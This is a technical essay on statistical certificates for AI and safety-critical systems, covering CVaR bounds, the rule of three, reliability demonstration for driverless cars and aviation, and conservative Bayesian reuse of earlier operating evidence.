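# Safety improvements without certificates: what tail performance estimates can and cannot justify

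## Tail estimates and certificates

Safety engineers care most about a system's worst cases. A warehouse robot that hits a shelf on five trips out of 100 can still have an excellent average score. A tail estimate is a number, calculated from test or service data, that measures how bad the worst outcomes are. A certificate is a statement that a risk is below a limit, given with an error probability and the assumptions under which it is valid. Developers of AI systems can often show a better tail estimate but no certificate, and someone must then decide whether to use the system without one.

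Suppose a team writes a new controller for such a robot. The team tests the old and new controllers on the same 1,000 simulated trips and scores each trip from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst possible outcome). The average loss over the worst 5% of trips falls from 40 to 20, which is below the company's limit of 30. However, a standard statistical check at 99% confidence is inconclusive. Both results are correct. The average loss over the worst 5% did halve in the simulation, but 1,000 trips are too few for that check to certify a figure below 30.

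### Measuring the tail

The tail is the worst small fraction of outcomes, and α always means that fraction: 5% for the robot. (Some papers label the same tail "95%", after the share of outcomes outside it.) The loss at which the tail starts is a quantile. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the smallest loss that at least 90% of outcomes do not exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Here are twenty invented losses, in order:

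0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 30, 50

With α = 10%, the tail holds the two largest of the twenty losses, 30 and 50, so CVaR is 40. The 90% quantile is 15 and the plain average is 8.35. If the 50 were a 90, CVaR would rise to 60 but the quantile would stay at 15. Whether a target set on the quantile was met would therefore be unaffected by the larger loss, which is the usual reason for preferring CVaR where severity matters. If the tail does not hold a whole number of losses, the next loss counts in part. At α = 12.5%, the tail of the original list holds two and a half losses, so CVaR is (50 + 30 + ½ × 15) / 2.5 = 35.

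The general definition, which also covers losses that vary continuously, is

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺] / α }

where L is the loss, E is the average over all cases, and (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero if it does not. The quantile is a value of t that gives the minimum. At t = 15 the original list yields 15 + 2.5 / 0.1, which is 40 again.

A CVaR computed this way describes only the cases in the sample. The company needs the figure for all the trips the robot could meet, and the sample may have missed the worst of them. An upper confidence bound deals with this: it is a limit computed from data so that the true value lies below it in at least a stated share of repeated samples. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, study programs that language models write to allocate computing resources, and their bound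 shows the working plainly. With n independent cases and an allowed error probability δ, the true share of cases beyond any given loss exceeds the observed share by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), except with probability δ. The method assigns this possibly unseen share the largest loss that can occur, M, and uses the observed losses for the rest of the tail:

U = [ (α − ε) × (average of the worst α − ε of observed losses) + ε × M ] / α

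For the robot, n = 1,000 and δ = 1% give ε = 4.8%. The bound therefore counts 4.8 percentage points of the 5% tail as total disasters at M = 100, and only the other 0.2 points, the two worst trips, come from the data. If those two trips average 60, U is about 98, so the team can be 99% confident that the tail average is no higher than about 98 on a scale that ends at 100. This is a vacuous certificate, a valid bound too loose to exclude anything of interest. Against a limit of 30, the verdict is "inconclusive".

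### What a missing certificate can mean

An uncertified improvement is an improvement in observed tail performance that no working certificate supports. The term covers three situations that people often treat as one.

A certificate may be missing because nobody attempted one. The developer may have measured the system before and after a change, seen a better result and stopped. Many self-improving language-model systems work this way by design. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes them as proposing a change to their own instructions or tools, scoring it on a finite set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. In such cases, the lack of a certificate reflects the developer's budget or habits and is not evidence about the system.

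A certificate can also be missing because a valid procedure ran and was inconclusive, as with the robot. This outcome is not evidence of danger. Had the team run 100,000 trips with the same pattern of losses, the upper bound would have dropped to about 29 and the controller would have passed, although nothing about the robot had changed. To show that the controller breaches the limit, the team would need a lower confidence bound above 30. Some training methods explicitly allow for an inconclusive outcome. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed that a learning algorithm return "No Solution Found" when the available data cannot support the required guarantee, and that its users then fall back on the existing system. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies this rule, so the message alone is not evidence that any particular candidate is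 unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the rule to language models. It uses one part of the data to select a candidate and another to compute an upper confidence bound on how harmful the candidate's answers are.

In the third situation, a certificate exists but its assumptions fail. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car controller never hits the car in front, on a trip of any length, given limits on reaction time and braking force. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the default setting of the simulator that came with the task, it lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. The proof is correct but does not apply to that simulator.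 This is the most worrying of the three situations because the certificate looks the same on paper as a sound one. The researchers found the mismatch only by inspecting the simulated agents by hand.

### Better than the old system, or safe enough

A certificate can support either of two claims, and neither implies the other. The absolute claim is that risk lies below an acceptable level. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) define safety in this way: risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. The comparative claim is only that the new system does better than the old one. Some invented tail averages show how the two come apart:

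| Old system | New system | Acceptable limit | Better than the old? | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 30 | yes | yes |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | yes | no |
| 15 | 25 | 30 | no | yes |

In the middle row, a certificate of improvement would be valid, but the new system would still have twice the acceptable risk. More data would only make it more certain that the figure is 20.

The certificates of Karimi and colleagues are comparative. They rest on the paired difference, the new system's loss minus the old system's loss on the same case, which stops a hard case from counting against whichever system happened to meet it. The mathematics is short. The tail average of a sum never exceeds the sum of the tail averages, and therefore

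CVaR(new) − CVaR(old) ≤ CVaR(new − old)

If the right-hand side is negative, the new system has the better tail. It also has the better average, because the mean of the worst differences is at least as large as the mean of all of them.

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. On 28,000 small server-placement problems that the team could solve exactly, the old method's costs averaged 2,173 above the best possible in its worst 5% of cases. The generated programs cut that gap by between 1,685 and 2,157. The paired figure put the reduction at only 6 to 28, because the cases with the worst differences were not the cases with the worst gaps. On a job-scheduling task, the old method already reached the best possible result in about 35% of cases. No replacement can beat it on those cases, so the worst 5% of differences can never be negative, and no candidate can earn the certificate,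 however well it does on the others.

### Statistical certificates and formal proofs

The robot's check is statistical and concerns how often things go wrong over a population of cases. It assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same population the system will meet in service, that no loss can exceed M, and that the team chose the candidate before looking at the test data. Even when these assumptions hold, the check has an error rate. At 99% confidence, a team that checks a hundred candidates with no real improvement among them should expect up to one false certificate.

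A formal proof covers every case inside a mathematical model of the system, including cases nobody has thought of, so it needs no sample and has no error rate of this kind. It does assume that the model matches the machine. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The hardware must work as described. About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on one family of processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. No other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers reasonably regard the list as a strength, because a reviewer can examine a few named items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

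A certificate for a neural network also assumes that the deployed network behaves like the one that was verified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verification tools prove facts about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its numbers, so its output can depend on the order of its additions, which can vary from run to run. For example, in double-precision arithmetic 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They prove that a tool can be right about every ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one.

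Proofs still have value. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a programmer ran automated testing tools on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, the tools found no memory faults in the program's own code. They did find two bugs, one in the underlying software that the proof assumed was correct and one in a file-reading component that nobody had tried to prove correct.

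### Ways to lose a certificate

The most common and least interesting cause is too little data. The margin ε shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases.

A loss with no known maximum is a harder problem, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Suppose an event happens on one trip in a million and causes a loss of 50 million. It adds 50 to the average loss per trip, but a sample of a thousand trips will almost certainly miss it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses an argument of this form to show that sampling alone cannot bound the average, because no number of samples is guaranteed to include every possible event. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the classical version, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, under which no method that works for every distribution can return a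 finite confidence interval for the mean of an unbounded quantity. CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so it has the same problem. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) avoids the problem by assuming that extreme losses become rare fast enough, but data that contain no extreme losses can hardly test that assumption.

The server-placement programs of Karimi and colleagues show that certification can depend heavily on M. All five programs beat the old method on the worst 5% of observed differences. Three of them compare their own answer with the old method's and return the better one, so they can never do worse. M is therefore zero for these three, and all of them received certificates. The other two skip that comparison. Karimi and colleagues could show only that the results of these two are never more than 134,000 worse than the old method's, and neither program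 received a certificate. Adding the comparison would have taken a few lines of code and would probably have been enough to certify them.

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for testing and those met in service, invalidates a certificate after it is issued. If the robot's simulated floors were all dry, the certificate covers only dry floors. For a learned system, it can be hard even to say which cases the data covered. The National Academies note that with camera or radar data, every input lies far from every other, so "coverage" has no clear meaning.

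Some outcomes that matter are never recorded. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a small example in which no number of such records would help. Outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population, half of them "yes" and half "no". One model always predicts "no" and another always predicts "yes", so they perform equally well on the records. If all the hidden outcomes are "no", the first model is wrong on one case in eight and its average error over the worst half of cases is 0.25, while the second model's is 1. If they are all "yes", the two models' results are reversed. A certificate requires either an outside assumption about how far hidden cases can differ from recorded ones or some of the missing outcomes. In a test on loans with known repayments, recovering a well-chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median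 of 61% of the estimated ambiguity.

The last way is to choose the winner on the same data used to judge it. The candidate with the best of several noisy scores is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new cases. Hu and Tang let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it beat the current version. When every round reused the same 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points when 256 questions were used. These figures are for average accuracy. The overstatement is probably larger for a tail estimate, which depends on a small fraction of the cases.

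A significance test on the winner does not correct this selection bias, because its error rate holds only for one candidate, fixed in advance and tested on fresh questions. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) reports that intervals that ignore the selection typically contain the true value less often than they should. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to confusing which candidate looked best on the tuning data with how well the whole tune-then-deploy procedure will do on new data. The remedy is to finish selection before evaluation begins. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) select the rules for human review of an AI agent on one set of cases, freeze them, and then test the combined system on cases that played no part in the choice.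 Fresh cases cost money, and a small number gives limited precision. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 untouched questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

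## What a limited sample can prove about rare failures

Suppose a team freezes its system, tests it on fresh cases drawn from real use, and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. How far above zero it could plausibly be depends on the number of cases tested, and showing that failures are rare takes a very large number.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

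(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded from 2.996. After 1,000 trips without a collision, a warehouse robot's collision rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence, and a single collision during the test raises the 95% figure to 4.7. The rule assumes that trials are independent and conditions are constant, so a thousand trips down one aisle are much weaker evidence about collisions across the building than a thousand trips around it.

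Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could make the equivalent case for injuries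 with about 4 million clean miles, or roughly two months of driving. (Prior beliefs change these numbers: Zhao and colleagues get 69 million or 476 million miles instead of 275 million, depending on how confident the assessor was before the test.)

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. By the same method, a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer at all.

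In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor asked why the calculation assumes only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million miles in less than six months. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already a deployment, and other road users bear the risk while the miles add up. A larger fleet therefore does not change Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which was about what a developer can demonstrate before release.

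### One failure per billion hours

Civil aviation has a much stricter target, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

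Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

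Most of Butler and Finelli's paper is about shortcuts that might avoid long testing. One is to find and repair bugs, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. The 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Extrapolating saves very little testing, even if we generously assume that the trend holds.

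Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to verify by testing. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts.

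Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly, because a short test can cover centuries of use. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception does not apply to flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a system that has never failed will continue to work. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t₀ hours without a failure,

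chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and only a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand. For a 95% chance of surviving some period, the system must first run without failure for 19 times as long. An assessor who starts with strong confidence in the system gets better odds, but nearly all of the final confidence comes from that starting belief rather than from the test.

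Other kinds of evidence also give limited support for believing that failures are rare. A good record in earlier projects is weak evidence. After ten successes in ten projects, and with no other information, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. For one command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure rose nearly fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also add a new fault. A formal proof covers a description of the system, which may not match the system itself.

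Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They argue that nobody can know in advance that software will be this reliable, and that better statistics will not help because the evidence is missing. They advise designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that good. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible.

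### Bounding the average of the worst cases

The rule of three counts failures, but most harm varies in severity. For CVaR, the corresponding tool is the bound behind the warehouse robot's figure of about 98 out of 100. Its allowance for unseen cases, ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) shows that the bound is a weighted average in which the worst possible loss b has weight ε/α and the observed tail has the remaining weight. When α ≤ ε, the bound is b, whatever the data.

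With 1,000 cases, losses between 0 and 1, a tail of α = 5% and an allowed error of 5%, ε is about 0.0387 and ε/α is about 0.774. The bound therefore assigns the maximum loss to more than three quarters of the tail, even if nobody observed such a loss. If the old system's CVaR is known from long service to be exactly 0.30, and the new system's CVaR in the 1,000 cases is 0.15, the new system's upper bound is at least 0.774 + 0.226 × 0.15, or about 0.81. This is above 0.30, so the sample can't certify an improvement even though the observed CVaR is half the old system's. Even a system with no losses in the 1,000 cases would have a bound of about 0.77.

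More cases help slowly. In the table below, the exact bound depends on how the losses are spread within the tail.

| Cases | Weight on the worst possible loss | Upper bound if observed CVaR is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| 60,000 | 0.10 | 0.24 to 0.25 |

Narrower tails require far more cases, because the number needed grows with 1/α². Getting the weight down to 0.10 takes about 1.5 million cases when the tail is the worst 1% instead of the worst 5%.

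The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much of this pessimism is unavoidable. If 0.3% of all cases were total disasters, a sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time, so a valid 95% bound has to allow for that possibility. Those cases would make up 6% of the tail (0.3% out of the worst 5%) and would add about 0.06 to CVaR. No method can therefore do much better than 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. The DKW bound is 0.81, so most of its pessimism comes from the method.

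The DKW inequality is loose here because it uses one value of ε for every loss. That value must be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where random variation is greatest. With 1,000 cases, an observed share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but a share near 5% has a standard error of only 0.7 points. Pariente and Indelman note that a single ε is too cautious for parts of the distribution, and they study values of ε that vary with the size of the loss.

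A method aimed at the tail can certify the same improvement with the same data. For any threshold t, CVaR is at most t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α, so an upper bound on the average excess over t also gives one on CVaR. Suppose the team fixes t = 0.10 before the test, and 50 of the 1,000 cases exceed it, with an average loss of 0.15. The average excess over all 1,000 cases is then 0.0025. The largest possible excess is 0.9, so let m = 0.0025/0.9 be the observed average as a fraction of that maximum, and let μ be the true one. A 1963 inequality of Hoeffding's gives the upper bound on μ as the larger solution of

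n × [ m ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)) ] = ln(1/δ)

Here μ is 0.0090, so the true average excess is at most 0.0081, and CVaR is at most 0.10 + 0.0081/0.05 = 0.26. This certifies with 95% confidence that the new system beats 0.30. In this example, the team failed to certify the improvement only because it used a loose method.

The DKW bound above is another form of the one in Thomas and Learned-Miller's *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019). They found it significantly tighter than a 2007 bound by Brown in most cases, though looser in some. In the example here, Brown's bound is tighter. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds √(5 ln(3/δ) / αn) to the observed CVaR, which gives 0.79. However, it requires a continuous distribution of losses, as Pariente and Indelman point out in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*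 (2026), and safety scores often fail this condition because they include many exact zeros.

A better method is therefore worth trying before the team concludes that an improvement cannot be proved. The team has to choose the method before it sees the results, because if it computes five bounds and reports the lowest, that bound may be low only by chance.

### Losses with no maximum

All of these bounds require a maximum possible loss. A trading system or a cyberattack may have no obvious maximum, in which case the Bahadur–Savage theorem (1956) applies. The idea behind its proof also works directly for CVaR.

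A second system can be identical to a well-behaved one except that one case in 100,000, at random, causes a loss of K. A sample of 1,000 cases misses this event 99% of the time, so any method that computes a 95% upper bound from the sample will nearly always return the same bound for both systems. But the second system's average loss is higher by about K/100,000, and its CVaR over the worst 5% is higher by about K/5,000. K can be arbitrarily large, so the true value can exceed any finite bound. To be valid for every K, a method would have to return an infinite bound for the well-behaved system in at least 94% of samples. A larger sample does not help, because the event can be made rarer and K larger.

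Assumptions about the tail rule out this trick by limiting what a rare event can cost. One common assumption is that losses are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme losses are at least as rare as under a bell curve with some known spread σ. It follows that

CVaR ≤ average loss + σ√(2 ln(1/α))

For the worst 5% of cases, CVaR is then at most about 2.4σ above the average, and for the worst 0.1% at most about 3.7σ. The data are needed only to estimate the average, while the margin above it depends entirely on the assumed σ. If that σ is too small, the certificate is wrong.

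*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* shows that the chance of a large error in the estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows, both for sub-Gaussian losses and for a class with somewhat heavier tails. However, a safety certificate needs a limit on the chance that the estimate is too low, and the paper's inequality limits the chance that it is too high.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavy-tailed losses, using a weaker condition on their moments and an estimator that cuts off extreme values. One such condition is a limit B on the average squared loss. The average loss when an event of probability η occurs is then at most √(B/η), so the event adds at most √(Bη) to the overall average, which shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. Methods that extrapolate from moderate failures to extreme ones also need assumptions about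 the tail.

A developer can also set a maximum by scoring outcomes on a scale that stops at 100. The resulting certificate is valid for the scores. But if one death already scores 100, fifty deaths also score 100, so a system that makes the worst accidents much worse could still pass.

### Outcomes that nobody records

When losses have a maximum, a large enough sample eventually narrows the bound, but it does not make up for missing outcomes. In Mansouri's example, where only a quarter of outcomes are recorded, even a billion more records would not let us rank the "always yes" and "always no" models.

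Mansouri assumes that the odds of "yes" differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and recorded cases that otherwise look alike. In the example, half of the recorded outcomes are "yes", so with Γ = 2, between one third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are "yes". Each model is then wrong on between 37.5% and 62.5% of the population, and its average error over the worst half is between 0.75 and 1. This range is much narrower than the original 0.25 to 1, but it is the same for both models, so the assumption still does not show which is better.

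In simulations, the average width of the certified range for CVaR fell from 0.61 to 0.15 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases. About 0.09 of the width came from the hidden outcomes rather than sampling error, and that part did not shrink.

The loan experiment tested whether the ambiguity matters for real comparisons. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, and compared three prediction models on their worst 5% of cases. With Γ set to 3, the method ranked 37 of the 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes that hidden cases are just like recorded ones, it ranked all 120 pairs across two tail levels and got 16 wrong. The test favoured the method in that 3 was the value used to hide the outcomes, which a real lender would not know.

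Mansouri chose which hidden outcomes to recover by their effect on the tail, so recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity. Recovering the same number at random removed only 16%. An outcome is useful to recover when it is uncertain and its two possible values would give very different tail losses. Cases where the model's prediction is least certain are often a poor choice, because a prediction near 50% is about equally wrong either way. The recovered outcomes were real repayments that Mansouri had hidden, but when a lender turns an applicant down, no repayment record exists. The most direct way to get one is to make some of the loans the lender would normally refuse.

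## Using earlier safe operation as evidence for a changed system

By the rule of three, a team with no earlier evidence needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that its system fails less than once in 1,000. Most teams have some earlier evidence, either from an older version with a long safe record or from the same system working well somewhere else. But when they update the software or move the system to a new city, that record no longer describes exactly what they want to release. The engineers usually believe, often for good reasons, that the change has not made the system less safe, but it is hard to decide how much the old record should count.

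Counting all of a system's earlier safe operation as evidence after a change is unsafe because the change may have made the system less safe. A bug fix sometimes adds a bug, and a new city may have kinds of junction that a self-driving car handles badly. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, none of the earlier operation counts, because past use is accepted as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this is too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still evidence after a change, though weaker. Discarding it would also force a developer who updates every month to begin the 3,000 trials again each time.

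### From partial beliefs to a worst case

Bayesian inference can give the old record partial weight. The assessor chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, before the test and updates it with the results. When the data contain few or no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. An engineer might point to similar projects to defend the statement "I am 80% sure that this system fails at most once in 10,000 trials", but could not defend a complete distribution.

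Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which goes back to *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* (2011), needs only the kind of statement the engineer can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the 80% statement, and CBI searches them for the one that gives the safety claim the least support after the test.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the system completes n trials without a failure. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because of all the rates the engineer vouched for, that one makes a clean run least likely. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of a clean run anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

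confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence in the claim is 83% after 200 clean trials and reaches 95% after about 1,730. No prior consistent with the stated belief gives lower confidence. An engineer who starts at 50% instead of 80% needs about 3,270 trials to reach 95%, which is more than the rule of three requires. No clean run, however long, can support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, because the engineer stated no belief about lower rates.

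### Putting a number on "no worse"

To use an old system's record as evidence about its replacement, the assessor also needs a belief about how the two systems' failure rates compare. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this belief as a probability φ that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. A typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown software with a version that everyone thinks is better.

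This belief is surprisingly weak by itself. If the old system is known to fail on a fraction p of demands, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − φ(1 − p)

If the old system's failure rate is p = 1 in 10,000 and we are φ = 99% confident that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, a hundred times the old rate. This is because the remaining 1% chance that the new system is worse comes with no limit on how much worse, so in the worst case it would then fail every time. A few successful tests would rule out that extreme. Without them, 99% confidence cannot support an expected failure rate below 1 in 100, however good the old system was.

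Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use an assessor's beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The new system has the same good case, but its bad case is only 1 in 100. After 100 clean tests of the new system, the borrowed prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.0010, while the correct prior gives 0.0036. The borrowed prior gives a lower rate because a system that fails one time in 10 would almost never pass 100 tests, so the assessor can dismiss the bad case. The new system's actual bad case would pass them 37% of the time, so it remains plausible.

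Engineers may have different reasons to believe that a changed system is no worse than the old one, and Salako and colleagues show that these reasons support different mathematical statements. One of the strongest reasons is the addition of an independent safety monitor that can only trigger the safe action. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one also failed, whatever the old failure rate was. Similarly, if a test includes difficult situations more often than real use does, and is otherwise realistic, the failure rate in service should be lower than in the test. Better development methods are weaker evidence, because they improve systems on average and this particular system may be an exception.

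How far a long record can help depends on whether the assessor's doubt is the same for every possible failure rate of the old system. If it is 10% whatever the rate, the old record cannot increase it. If the assessor says only that the overall doubt is 10%, all of it might apply to the case where the old system was nearly perfect. A long clean record makes that case more likely, so it could increase the doubt.

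### Winter driving as evidence about summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to a driverless car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The paper counts driving in scenarios, each a single traffic situation from start to finish. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

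They report that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 0.844 in the claim when there is no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which it levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

The confidence figures appear to be too high for the stated beliefs. With no winter record, the formula above gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior satisfies all of the assessor's beliefs:

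| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Weight after the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | zero | just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

Each weight is the prior probability multiplied by the chance of a clean record. The claim is true in the top and bottom rows, so confidence is 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030), or 0.847. A guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than this. The estimate of the winter record's value is more robust. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones. Either way, the old record helps, but each old scenario counts for much less than a new one.

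The second row of the table, a car that is perfect in winter and poor in summer, limits how much the winter record can help. Clean winter driving never counts against this row, while every other row loses weight. Confidence therefore peaks at about 0.86 after about 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls to 0.76 after 10,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same effect earlier and called it "too good to be true". In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. Given a 90% prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, that record gives 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, no further driving is necessary. At 99% certainty the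 car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed in the first city with no earlier record, because the assessor began with a strong belief about the car in the first city but believes only that it is probably no worse in the second. An assessor who has direct reasons to trust the car in the second city should state them as a separate belief, as in the winter and summer example.

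### When a clean record lowers confidence

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent. For tests of this kind, *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* also assumes that the checking program detects every failure and that test cases appear as often as they would in real use. If any of these assumptions is false, a system can pass many tests for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

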